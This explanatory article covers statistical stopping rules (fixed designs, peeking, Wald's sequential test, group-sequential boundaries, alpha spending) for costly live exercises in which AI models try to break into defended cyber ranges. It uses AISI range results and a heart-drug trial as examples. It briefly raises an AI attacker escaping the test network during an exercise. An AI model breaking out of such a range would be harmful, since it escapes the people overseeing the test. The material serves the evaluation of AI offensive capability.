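# Sequential and adaptive stopping designs for costly live AI intrusion exercises

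## Live AI intrusion exercises and the problem of stopping early

A live AI intrusion exercise is a test in which an AI system tries to break into a prepared computer network while people defend it. Organisers want to learn how often the system gets past an active defence. One attempt reveals little about that rate, so they plan several, and each one uses up skilled staff time and a prepared network. A sequential design lets organisers analyse results as they arrive and end the exercise once they have enough evidence. An adaptive design lets them use the results so far to change later attempts, for example by choosing which defenders the system meets. Statisticians developed both kinds of design for other uses, mainly clinical trials. No organiser of a live AI intrusion exercise appears to have published a stopping rule fixed in advance, so anyone who wants one today has to borrow it from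 another field.

### What happens in a match

A match is one attempt by an AI attacker against one defended network. The attacker is usually a language model that can run commands on a computer, and it starts with a foothold, such as a machine already connected to the network. The network is normally a cyber range, a simulated company network built for testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a range called "The Last Ones" with about 20 machines in four subnets, and an attacker needs 32 steps to take it over completely. The defending team, or "blue team", watches the network and can respond by cutting off a machine, resetting a password or blocking a connection. A referee starts the clock, enforces the limits and decides whether the attacker reached its objective.

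Organisers have to define success before the exercise begins. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, published by Help Net Security in December 2026, described a narrow definition used in an AISI test called Zero Energy, where the attacker had to recover the password hash of a single administrator account. Such pass/fail scoring is easy to judge and analyse, but it loses information because a run that stalls near the end scores the same as one that never got started. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports both full successes and steps completed for the Anthropic model. The model took over The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten.

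Nobody was defending the network in those ten attempts. AISI wrote that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, so AISI could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* repeated that the ranges "currently lack" these features. Even Zero Energy, a harder range with automated protection on its machines, had no human or AI incident response. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that the deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had warned that the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. This lack of evidence about defended networks is the main argument for live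 matches. Another is that AISI expected undefended ranges to become too easy to tell the strongest models apart. It announced work on ranges with monitoring and real-time response.

### Why people make a match expensive

An unattended run is cheap. AISI put the price of a full-length run on its ranges at roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's models, and much less for some others. Twenty-one runs at $85 cost under $1,800.

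Using human defenders adds labour to every match. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) covered a student defence competition in which each college team had eight members. If a team of that size spends one day on each match, 21 matches take 168 person-days of defenders' time, plus the time of the referees and the engineers who reset the network. Preparation takes more time still. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An unattended test also needs this preparation, but it can then use the same network repeatedly.

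Reusing a range is harder when people defend it. An AI model that keeps no memory between runs can attack the same range ten times as if each were the first, but a defending team that has seen where the attacker came in will look there next time. Organisers who want comparable matches therefore need a fresh team or a fresh scenario for each. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report by the research institute RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argued that useful tests will probably still need active defenders. They conceded that such tests are far more complex and expensive to construct, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are, so a success rate measured against one team may not hold against another.

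### A series of 21 matches

Suppose organisers want to know whether an attacker succeeds in more than 20% of matches. They plan a series, meaning a sequence of matches from which they will draw one conclusion. If they accepted three successes in ten matches as sufficient evidence, they would often be wrong, because an attacker whose true rate is exactly 20% succeeds at least three times in ten matches about 32% of the time.

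The standard way to limit such mistakes starts with a null hypothesis, a claim that the organisers keep unless the results are strong evidence against it. Here the null hypothesis is that the attacker's true success rate is 20% or lower. The false positive rate, written α, is the chance of declaring that the success rate is above 20% when it is not. Organisers usually cap α at 5% and calculate it for a true success rate of exactly 20%, the value under the null hypothesis at which a false positive is most likely. They also choose an alternative, a success rate that they would not want to miss, here 50%. Power is the chance of declaring that the success rate is above 20% if it is really 50%.

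If every match has the same chance *p* of success and no match affects another, the chance of exactly *k* successes in 21 matches is

C(21, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(21 − *k*),

where C(21, *k*) counts the ways of choosing which *k* matches succeed. With *p* = 0.2, the terms from *k* = 8 upwards add up to 4.3%. Starting from 7 they add up to 10.9%, which is too much. So the organisers play all 21 matches and declare the attacker above 20% if it wins at least 8. With *p* = 0.5 the same terms add up to 90.5%, which is the power. The number 21 is not arbitrary: it is the smallest number of matches that keeps the false positive rate under 5% and the power above 90%.

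Doctors have long asked this type of question in single-arm trials, where they give every patient the same new treatment and compare the response rate with a fixed threshold. One worked example in *Applications of the prediction of satisfaction design* tests a response rate of 30% against one of 50%, with at most 50 patients.

An attacker with fewer than 8 successes is not necessarily harmless, because one with a true success rate of 35% reaches 8 in only 46% of series. The analysis also depends heavily on the assumption that matches are independent and have the same chance of success, which is easier to defend for unattended runs than for people, who learn, tire and differ in skill.

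### What peeking does

After seven matches, the attacker has won four. An attacker with a true win rate of exactly 20% would win at least four of seven only 3.3% of the time, which is under 5%. With 14 expensive matches still to play, there seems to be little reason to continue.

An analysis made while more matches could still follow is an interim look. A stopping rule determines, from the results so far, whether to end the series. The lecture notes *Early Stopping* list good reasons to use one: observations cost money, waiting takes time, and in medicine it can be wrong to keep giving patients the worse treatment. Ending data collection because of what the data show is called optional stopping. Whether it does harm depends on the analysis that follows, and with ordinary 5% tests it does. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, described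 the bad version, which researchers call "peeking". Experimenters find that a result is not quite significant, do a few more experiments, test again, and carry on until they get a significant result or give up.

Suppose the organisers in the running example look at the results after 7, 14 and 21 matches. At each look they apply the ordinary 5% threshold, which is the smallest number of successes that an attacker with a true success rate of 20% would reach no more than 5% of the time in a series of that length. The thresholds are 4, 6 and 8 successes. The table gives the chances for an attacker whose true rate is exactly 20%.

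| Look after | Successes needed | Chance of reaching them, taken alone | Chance of a first false alarm here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 matches | 4 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 14 matches | 6 | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| 21 matches | 8 | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Whole series | | | 7.9% |

The last column has to leave out series that have already stopped. A false alarm at 14 matches therefore begins with three or fewer successes in the first seven, and the next seven must supply the rest:

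- 3 successes, then at least 3 more: 0.1147 × 0.1480 = 0.0170
- 2 successes, then at least 4 more: 0.2753 × 0.0333 = 0.0092
- 1 success, then at least 5 more: 0.3670 × 0.0047 = 0.0017
- no success, then at least 6: 0.0001

These add up to 2.8%. For the third look, the probability that a series is still running with 5 successes after 14 matches is 0.0746, and the probability that it then gets the 3 or more additional successes it needs is 0.1480, which gives 0.0746 × 0.1480 = 0.0110. Series with 4 successes add 0.0055, and those with 3 or fewer add 0.0013, for a total of 1.8%. The three looks together give 7.9%, compared with 4.3% for the fixed design.

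The extra 3.6 points come from series in which a weak attacker got lucky early but would have finished with fewer than 8 successes if the organisers had continued.

Peeking is tempting because it saves matches and slightly raises power. When an attacker's true rate is 50%, half of all series end after seven matches, and the average series takes about 12 matches instead of 21. Power rises to 92.3% because a strong attacker, like a weak one, gets three chances to pass. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* notes that in psychology and similar fields, too, peeking raises both the false positive rate and power.

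If the organisers test after every match, by the same arithmetic the false positive rate rises further, to 11.6%. About a third of those false alarms come at the second match, because two successes out of two have a probability of 4% and so already count as significant.

The classic figures come from Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe, who in 1969 calculated what happens when researchers apply a two-sided 5% test after every new observation. Ludbrook reprints part of their table:

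| Tests made | False positive rate, normally distributed measurements | False positive rate, pass/fail outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

Textbooks mostly repeat the middle column. For fewer looks, Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives false-alarm rates of 8% for two tests, 11% for three and 14% for five, and notes that the rate climbs to 100% if testing never ends. The right-hand column is the better guide for a short series of matches. Its null hypothesis is a success rate of 50%, under which five identical results in a row have a probability of 6.25%. This is above 5%, so the first five tests cannot raise a false alarm. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) checked this column by simulation and found similar rates, such as 17% after 50 tests. The running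 example shows the same effect in a milder form. Pass/fail scoring produces whole numbers of successes, so the false-alarm rates at the three thresholds are 3.3%, 4.4% and 4.3% instead of the full 5%. This is largely why three looks produce an overall rate of 7.9%, which is still above 5% but lower than Pocock's 11%.

For years, medical researchers peeked at trial results without correcting for it. Pocock reported a survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 of which had interim analyses. Of the 38 for which there was an answer about stopping rules, 22 had none. Pocock proposed fixing the number of looks in advance and making each test stricter. For example, a trial with ten looks should stop only for a difference significant at about the 1% level. McPherson had published a table of such stricter levels in 1974. Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article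 on sequential analysis* that he also insisted on stating the number and timing of the looks in the trial protocol beforehand.

The stricter levels make it harder to reach a conclusion at the last look. Pocock analysed a lymphoma trial as if its organisers had planned five looks, each at the 1.58% level. At the last look, the difference between the treatments was significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at the stricter one, so he called it "interesting but inconclusive". Organisers of a live exercise would have to accept that they could pay for all 21 matches and get a similar result.

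### Four reasons to stop, and a different decision

Organisers may want to end a series once the attacker has shown what it can do, and they can sometimes do so without affecting the result. The fixed design's verdict cannot change after the attacker's eighth success, or after its fourteenth failure, since at most seven successes are then possible. Organisers who stop at whichever comes first keep exactly the 4.3% false positive rate and the 90.5% power of the full series. They play about 15.6 matches on average against an attacker that succeeds 50% of the time, and 17.3 against one that succeeds 20% of the time. In the peeking example, the false positive rate rose because organisers could declare success on four or six wins, not because they stopped early. A rule that allows this needs stricter thresholds to compensate.

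Futility is the opposite case, where a positive conclusion is still possible but unlikely. An attacker with one success after 14 matches would have to win all seven remaining matches to reach eight. Even at a true success rate of 50%, the chance of that is 1 in 128. Ending the series there cannot create a false positive. It can reduce power, because a strong attacker sometimes starts badly, and a looser futility rule stops more of the series in which such an attacker would have recovered.

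Some organisers care more about estimating the success rate than about testing whether it exceeds a threshold, so they stop when the estimate is precise enough. Twenty-one matches are very few for this purpose. Eight successes in 21 matches give an observed rate of 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 62%. The interval extends below 20%, even though the attacker's rate was above 20% according to the test, because the interval allows a 2.5% error probability on each side while the test allows 5% on one side. An organiser who wanted to determine whether the rate was nearer 25% or 55% would have to run many more matches after the test had ended.

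The remaining reason to stop early is harm, which can occur between planned looks. *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Skovlund, 1998) names serious side effects, along with a conclusive result, as a main reason for ending a trial early. In an intrusion exercise, the obvious danger is an attack that leaves the test network. The risk depends on the set-up. In one set of 122 runs with seven models, AISI deliberately left internet access on to test the models under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. A referee in such an exercise needs the authority to halt play at once, whatever the score. Organisers should also decide beforehand how to count an abandoned match. An attacker that breaks out of the test network may well have been about to succeed, so dropping such matches will make it look weaker than it is.

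These reasons can conflict. Skovlund suggests treating statistical stopping rules as guidelines and weighing them alongside whatever else the people in charge know. This is sensible when the concern is harm, but riskier when organisers override a rule because a result looks exciting, since the calculated false positive rate holds only if they follow the rule.

All four concern whether to play another match, but organisers can also choose which opponent to play next. With three AI attackers and 21 matches, they could give each attacker seven, or use the early results to give more matches to the attackers they are still unsure about. With one attacker and several defending teams, they could pick the team they would learn most from testing next. Either choice may save more staff time than stopping early, but it undermines the arithmetic above, which assumes the same chance of success in every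 match. If the organisers switch from a strong team to a weak one halfway through, eight successes in 21 come from a mixture of two success rates, and the 4.3% calculated for a single rate is no longer their error rate for either team.

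## An AI attacker that won every run: AISI's Zero Energy test and Wald's sequential test

A stopping rule is easiest to work out when one attacker faces the same network every time. AISI's test on Zero Energy, the hardened range with no human defenders, came close to that. Two of the three models succeeded in every completed run, so AISI could have stopped much sooner and still concluded that they were strong attackers, though it would have known less about how strong they were.

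### The Zero Energy results

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and "no deliberately planted route to compromise", according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Engadget reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

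Three OpenAI models attempted the test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though press reports do not give the number of attempts. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security.

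| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | no success | no success |

A configuration error made the test easier than AISI intended. The models could access internal systems from the start that they should have had to work to reach, although they still had no login credentials. More runs would not have corrected for this, because every run would have had the same advantage. Mathur reports that AISI will fix the error and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

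AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable claim about the models' skill, since better tools or a human helper could improve their results. But the findings are not a floor for the models' success rate against a defending team, which AISI did not measure.

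### How Wald's test works

During the Second World War, a US Navy officer who tested ordnance pointed out that fixed plans kept crews firing long after an experienced observer could tell how the test would end. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in a wartime statistics group at Columbia University, devised the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) in 1943 to address this problem and published it in 1945.

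After every match, the test compares two hypotheses, which in the running example are true success rates of 20% and 50%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the results so far if the rate is 50%, divided by their probability if the rate is 20%. It starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each failure by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

The organisers keep playing while the ratio stays between two bounds, which they calculate from the error rates they are willing to accept. With α = 5% and β = 10%, where β is the chance of missing an attacker whose rate is 50%, these are

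upper bound = (1 − β)/α = 0.90/0.05 = 18

lower bound = β/(1 − α) = 0.10/0.95 ≈ 0.105.

If the ratio reaches 18, they declare that the attacker's win rate is above 20%. If it falls to 0.105, they end the series without declaring that. An attacker that wins its first four matches raises the ratio to 2.5, 6.25, 15.6 and then 39.1, which ends the series. Losing the first five matches also ends it, because the ratio falls to 0.095.

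Mixed results take longer. Four wins spread over seven matches, enough to pass an ordinary 5% test in the peeking example, give a ratio of only 9.5, so the series continues. Organisers don't need to calculate the ratio during the exercise, because they can turn the two bounds into counts of successes beforehand:

| Matches played | Declare above 20% at | End without declaring at |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 successes | 0 successes |
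| 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 11 | 6 | 2 |
| 14 | 7 | 3 |
| 17 | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 9 | 5 |

The series also ends if the attacker reaches the number in the middle column one match earlier, for example with four successes in four matches or five in seven.

### Why checking after every match is safe here

Testing after every match with an ordinary 5% threshold gave a false positive rate of 11.6% in the running example. Wald's test also checks after every match, but its upper bound limits the false positive rate. Every sequence of results that ends at that bound is at least 18 times as probable for an attacker with a 50% success rate as for one with a 20% rate, so the total probability of these sequences is also at least 18 times as high at 50%. The total at 50% cannot exceed 1, so the total at 20% cannot exceed 1/18, or 5.6%. The same argument at the lower bound limits the chance of missing a 50% attacker to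 10.5%.

These limits are slightly looser than the 5% and 10% the organisers asked for. The requested rates would be exact if the ratio always landed on a bound, but it usually overshoots, as it does when a fourth straight win takes it to 39.1. In this case, the overshoot makes both error rates lower than requested. Adding up the probabilities of all possible sequences gives a false positive rate of about 3.4% and a miss rate of about 8.8%.

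The likelihood ratio is also a simple e-value, a measure of evidence that behaves like the payoff of a fair bet against the null hypothesis. If the true rate is 20%, each match multiplies the ratio by 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1 on average.

### How many matches it takes

The average length is easier to estimate with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Each success adds 0.916 to the logarithm of the ratio and each failure subtracts 0.470. The bounds become 2.890 and −2.251.

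If the attacker's true rate is 50%, the average step is

0.5 × 0.916 − 0.5 × 0.470 = 0.223.

About 90% of series end at the upper bound and 10% at the lower one, so the average finishing point is

0.9 × 2.890 − 0.1 × 2.251 = 2.376.

Dividing the average distance by the average step gives 2.376/0.223, or about 10.6 matches. At a true rate of 20%, the average step is −0.193 and the average finishing point is −1.994, which gives about 10.3 matches.

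This calculation again ignores the overshoot. The exact averages are 12.6 matches at a true rate of 50% and 11.5 at 20%, still well below 21.

In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, among all tests whose two error rates are no higher than those of the SPRT, none needs fewer matches on average at either hypothesised rate. At these rates, a designer therefore does not have to give up speed against weak attackers to gain speed against strong ones.

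The theorem covers only those two rates, and the test can take much longer when the attacker's true rate is between them. At a true rate of about 34%, the effects of successes and failures on the ratio cancel out on average, so the ratio moves between the bounds until it crosses one by chance. At a true rate of 35%, the test takes 18.5 matches on average, and about 30% of series are still undecided after 21 matches and about 9% after 40. The test is certain to end eventually, but there is no upper limit on the number of matches it can take.

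Organisers with a fixed budget therefore need a maximum length and a rule for series that reach it undecided. In the running example, a series still undecided after 21 matches has between six and nine successes. The organisers could call all of these series inconclusive, which would lower the false positive rate to 2.9% and the power to 78.5%. Or they could use the fixed design's threshold and declare the attacker's success rate above 20% if it has at least eight successes. The last row of the table uses the second option. The first row shows the fixed design, stopped as soon as its verdict cannot change.

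| Design | False positive rate | Power | Average matches at 20% | Average at 35% | Average at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 8 in 21 | 4.3% | 90.5% | 17.3 | 18.3 | 15.6 |
| SPRT with no maximum | 3.4% | 91.2% | 11.5 | 18.5 | 12.6 |
| SPRT with a maximum of 21 | 4.8% | 87.6% | 10.5 | 13.9 | 11.5 |

With a maximum of 21 matches, the SPRT needs four to seven fewer on average than the fixed design, but has about three percentage points less power. That seems a good trade for most live exercises. Organisers who insist on 90% power would have to allow a few more matches or accept a higher false positive rate.

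### A hypothetical replay of AISI's runs

If AISI had used this rule on Zero Energy with the running example's rates of 20% and 50%, GPT-6.2 Astra's series would have ended after four runs instead of 12, and GPT-6 Astra's after its first four completed runs. These rates are not AISI's, so this is only an illustration.

Leaving out the interrupted run is reasonable because its cause had nothing to do with the attack. Including it would also have made little difference. If AISI had counted it as a failure and it had come among the first four runs, the series would have needed one more run, because the ratio after five runs would have been 2.5⁴ × 0.625 = 24.4, which is above 18.

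GPT-5.6 Sol's series would have ended after five failures, provided AISI gave it that many attempts. Those failures would have been evidence against a 50% success rate, the only alternative in the test, but would not have shown that Sol's true rate was below 20%. An attacker with a 35% rate fails five times in a row about 12% of the time.

AISI's earlier results would have been harder to settle. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Six successes in ten would have ended the series in the attacker's favour by the tenth run, whatever their order. Three in ten leave the ratio at 0.58, near its starting value, and in 105 of the 120 possible orders the series would still have been running after ten runs. The rule saves the most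 runs when an attacker nearly always wins or nearly always loses.

### What the later runs bought

Four wins are enough to reject a success rate of 20%, but they provide little evidence about whether the true rate is 60% or 95%. Organisers can estimate how low the true rate could plausibly be by calculating its one-sided 95% lower bound. After *n* wins in a row, this bound is the rate *p* at which such a run would happen 5% of the time, so they find it by solving *p*ⁿ = 0.05.

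The bound is 0.47 for four wins in four runs and 0.78 for 12 in 12. GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs give 0.76, or 0.66 if the interrupted run counts as a failure. An attacker with a true win rate of 75% wins its first four runs 32% of the time but its first 12 only about 3% of the time, so four wins would not distinguish it from an attacker that almost never fails.

The bound of 0.47 is still valid here despite the stop at four runs, because four wins in four is the strongest result the rule permits and its probability is *p*⁴ with or without the rule. The observed success rate is less trustworthy, because estimates from series that stop on good results tend to be too high.

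AISI also learned more about speed and cost from the other eight runs. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of the median for each. Defenders need to know about such fast runs because they leave less time to respond, and a set of four runs might easily not have included one.

So whether to stop early depends on how the organisers will use the result. If they only need to know whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict, four wins may be enough. If they want to compare two strong models, or to check next year whether a new defence has reduced the success rate from 90% to 70%, they need the later runs, and a rule designed for a quick decision will end the exercise too soon.

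### AgentAssay: the same test on everyday AI agents

Software developers face a related problem when they change an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks) and want to know whether it has got worse. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a technical report on a testing framework of the same name, uses the SPRT to decide when the agent has repeated a task enough times.

The hypotheses have different roles from those in the running example. The null hypothesis is that the agent still passes at least 90% of its trials, and the alternative is that its pass rate has dropped to 80% or lower. With the same α and β as above, Bhardwaj gives 109 trials for a fixed design. The sequential test is supposed to need an average of 52 trials if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse, which is 52% and 69% fewer.

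These numbers do not match the formulas printed with them. The formula for the fixed design gives 190 trials, but a standard calculation for comparing one agent with a fixed threshold gives about 102, so 109 is a plausible baseline. The formulas for the average length give about 54 trials in both cases, which saves about half of the 109, so the 69% looks like an error.

Bhardwaj also reports that the SPRT cut the number of trials by 78% in experiments with five models and three kinds of task. A reduction that large is possible for an agent that almost always passes. An agent that never fails would end the test after 20 trials, 80% fewer than a fixed design of 100. The reduction is unlikely to be as large for an attacker whose success rate is close to one of the organisers' hypotheses.

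AgentAssay can also start a new test from old results, which Bhardwaj calls a "warm start". The ratio begins at the value that earlier trials reached instead of at 1. Organisers of a live exercise could use this to replace expensive matches with cheap unattended runs, but Bhardwaj's error guarantee requires the old and new success rates to be close, and adding a defending team could separate them. If the organisers carried over GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 wins on Zero Energy, the ratio would start at 2.5¹², or about 59,600, and the series would end before the first match with defenders.

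### What a saved match is worth

The 7,605 trials in the AgentAssay experiments cost $227, or about three cents each. At that price, a stopping rule is worth using only because developers repeat their tests so often.

Stopping early would also have saved little on Zero Energy. Skipping eight runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median price would have saved about $1,340, and skipping seven of GPT-6 Astra about $3,000. The extra runs give a much better estimate, and they cost little compared with building the range.

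Stopping early might have taken longer. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. Twelve runs with a median of 15.4 hours and a minimum of 5.3 add up to at least 124 hours, but four days have only 96, so some runs must have overlapped. Wald's test can avoid every unnecessary run only if each result is known before the next run begins. Four runs of median length, one after another, would take about 62 hours, while 12 simultaneous runs take only as long as the slowest.

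Stopping early saves far more money when people defend the network. If eight defenders had to cover a match as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, they would spend 8 × 15.4 = 123 person-hours on it, and skipping eight such matches would save about 986 person-hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is about $49,000, compared with $1,340 for the unattended runs. Seven matches as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run would cost about $119,000 in defenders' time. A real exercise would probably have a shorter time limit, and the defenders might end some attacks quickly, but labour would still cost far more than computing.

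Matches that use the same staff also must run one after another, which suits a stopping rule applied after each result. But an organiser who has hired defenders and reserved a network for 21 matches saves little by stopping after four, unless the defenders can be released under their contract or have other work to do. It may be more practical to book matches in blocks and decide after each block whether to continue.

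## The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial: planned looks, error budgets and futility

Medical statisticians use the term "group-sequential design" for a plan that allows stopping only between blocks. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial (BHAT), which ended nine months early in October 1981, was one of the first major trials to use such a design with very strict early thresholds. Its statisticians later published the figures and the arguments for and against stopping.

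### Seven planned looks at a heart drug

BHAT tested whether propranolol, a beta blocker, reduced deaths among people who had recently had a heart attack. Earlier trials had given unclear answers, partly because some were too small. Friedman, DeMets and Hardy report in *Data and Safety Monitoring in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial* that the trial randomly assigned propranolol or a placebo to 3,837 patients aged 30 to 69. The planners wanted 90% power to detect a fall in three-year mortality from 18% to about 13%, using a two-sided 5% test.

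An independent board of experts planned seven reviews of the deaths, roughly six months apart, from May 1979 to June 1982. At each review it calculated a logrank statistic, which compares when deaths occur in the two groups and expresses the difference as a number of standard errors. In a single 5% test, anything above 1.96 would be significant. The board used higher thresholds, which started far above 1.96 and fell towards it during the trial.

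| Review | Logrank statistic | Threshold for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 (second) | above 1.96 | 3.86 |
| April 1981 (fifth) | 2.34 | 2.44 |
| October 1981 (sixth) | 2.82 | 2.23 |

With an ordinary 5% test, the board could have declared success in October 1979, while the trial was still recruiting patients. The decision was harder at the fifth review, because BHAT's statistic was only 0.10 short of the threshold and a similar trial of another beta blocker, timolol, had just reported that deaths fell from 16.2% to 10.4%. The board continued the trial. Everyone in BHAT was by then at least six months past their heart attack, and nobody had shown that starting a beta blocker that late did any good, so the board saw no ethical reason to move the placebo patients to the drug.

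Six months later the statistic crossed the threshold. After an average of 25 months, 7.2% of the propranolol group had died, compared with 9.8% of the placebo group. That is about one fewer death for every 38 patients treated.

### A close vote

The board still had to decide whether to stop. It first asked how likely the result was to remain significant at the planned end if propranolol had no further effect in the last nine months. This is a form of conditional power, the chance of a positive final result given the results so far and an assumption about the remaining data. *An aid to data monitoring in long-term clinical trials* (Halperin, Lan and colleagues, 1982) describes how to use conditional power to stop a trial for success if a positive result is very likely even with no further benefit, or for failure if a positive result is very unlikely even under optimistic assumptions.

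Stopping for success in this way raises the false positive rate only slightly. Suppose a board stops whenever the conditional power, calculated under the null hypothesis, is at least γ. If the null hypothesis is true, at least a share γ of the stopped trials would have ended with a positive result anyway. At most a share α of all trials would end that way, so the board stops at most a share α/γ of all trials. For BHAT, the most likely forecast of future deaths gave a limit of 5.5%, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.91.

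Other arguments for stopping had little to do with the statistic. The consent form told patients that the study would stop as soon as researchers knew the drug was beneficial, and some argued that this was a contract. Another nine months would also have added little precision to the results for the first two years. The argument for continuing was that doctors would be giving propranolol indefinitely and needed results beyond three years, and that they might find a shortened trial less convincing. Friedman and colleagues report that the vote to recommend stopping was close. The sponsor accepted the recommendation. The data went to about three years, and NHLBI's *The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial (BHAT)*, a summary by the US institute that sponsored the trial, recommends the drug for "at least three years".

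A monitoring board usually has three to nine outside experts, including a statistician and often an ethicist, according to the University of Washington course notes *Interim Monitoring* (2023). The board sees interim results that are hidden from the people running the trial. Similar reasons apply for keeping the score private in a live intrusion exercise. Defenders who know the attacker needs one more success may change how they play, and a company testing its own model has an interest in when the series ends.

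The board itself should know which group received which treatment. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the board chose to see the results without knowing which group received the drugs. In September 1988 it found 19 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests in one group and 3 in the other, and let the trial continue. Seven months later the count was 35 to 13. The board then asked which group was which and learned that the group with more deaths had received the drugs. The University of Washington notes conclude that hiding group assignments from a board is a mistake.

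Boards may also overrule a threshold. DeMets and Lan (1994) point out in *Interim Analysis* that continuing after a crossing can only lower the false positive rate, but a board that stops before a crossing, perhaps because of news from another trial, cannot claim a significant result.

### Equal thresholds or strict early ones

For a trial with *K* equally spaced looks, Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that falls as results accumulate:

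threshold at look *k* = *C* × √(*K*/*k*).

The constant *C* depends on the number of looks and the permitted false positive rate. For BHAT's seven looks it is 2.063, so the threshold was 2.063 × √(7/5) = 2.44 at the fifth look and 2.063 × √(7/6) = 2.23 at the sixth.

Multiplying the statistic by √(*k*/*K*) turns it into a running total, to which each block of patients adds an independent amount. O'Brien and Fleming require the same total at every look. An early result has to be extreme to reach that total because only a few patients have contributed.

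The table compares the methods for three equally spaced looks and a one-sided false positive rate of 2.5%, the usual choice in drug trials. The last two columns show versions of the methods that the next part explains.

| Look | Pocock threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold | Error spent so far, Pocock type | Error spent so far, O'Brien–Fleming type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.289 | 3.471 | 1.13% | 0.01% |
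| 2 | 2.289 | 2.454 | 1.91% | 0.60% |
| 3 | 2.289 | 2.004 | 2.50% | 2.50% |

The disadvantage of Pocock's method is its high final threshold, which left his lymphoma example without a conclusion. A trial with interim looks needs more patients to keep the same power. In one example from the University of Washington notes, a trial needs 165 patients per group with no interim looks, 168 with four looks of the O'Brien–Fleming type, and 195 with four of the Pocock type. *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, a manual for the widely used statistics program SAS, notes that Pocock himself does not advocate using his thresholds to stop a trial early with a positive result.

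The first patients in a trial may differ from later ones, which gave BHAT's board another reason to distrust early results. The first few matches of an intrusion exercise are also likely to differ from later ones, because referees are still learning the rules and engineers are still finding faults in the network. If the attacker does well in those matches, organisers should want more evidence than they would later on.

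### Alpha spending: when the schedule changes

The O'Brien–Fleming formula assumes equal amounts of new information between looks. BHAT's board met on a calendar schedule, and deaths do not occur evenly over time. Simulations later showed that the uneven spacing probably had little effect on the error rate. But critics also asked what would have happened if the board had wanted an extra meeting between the fifth and sixth reviews, or another one a month after the sixth. The formula did not allow for extra meetings, because its constant depends on the planned number of looks.

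Gordon Lan and David DeMets, who was one of BHAT's statisticians, solved this problem in 1983. Their method treats the permitted false positive rate, α, as a budget. Before the trial, the organisers choose a spending function α\*(*t*), which sets how much of the budget they may have used by the time a fraction *t* of the planned information has been collected. The function starts at 0 and reaches α at *t* = 1. In a trial that counts patients, *t* is the number observed so far divided by the planned total, and in one that counts deaths, it is the number of deaths so far divided by the expected total.

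Common choices for a one-sided test are

O'Brien–Fleming type: α\*(*t*) = 2 − 2Φ(*z* / √*t*)

Pocock type: α\*(*t*) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)*t*)

power family: α\*(*t*) = α × *t*^φ.

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2, and φ is a number the organisers choose. A larger φ saves more of the budget for the end.

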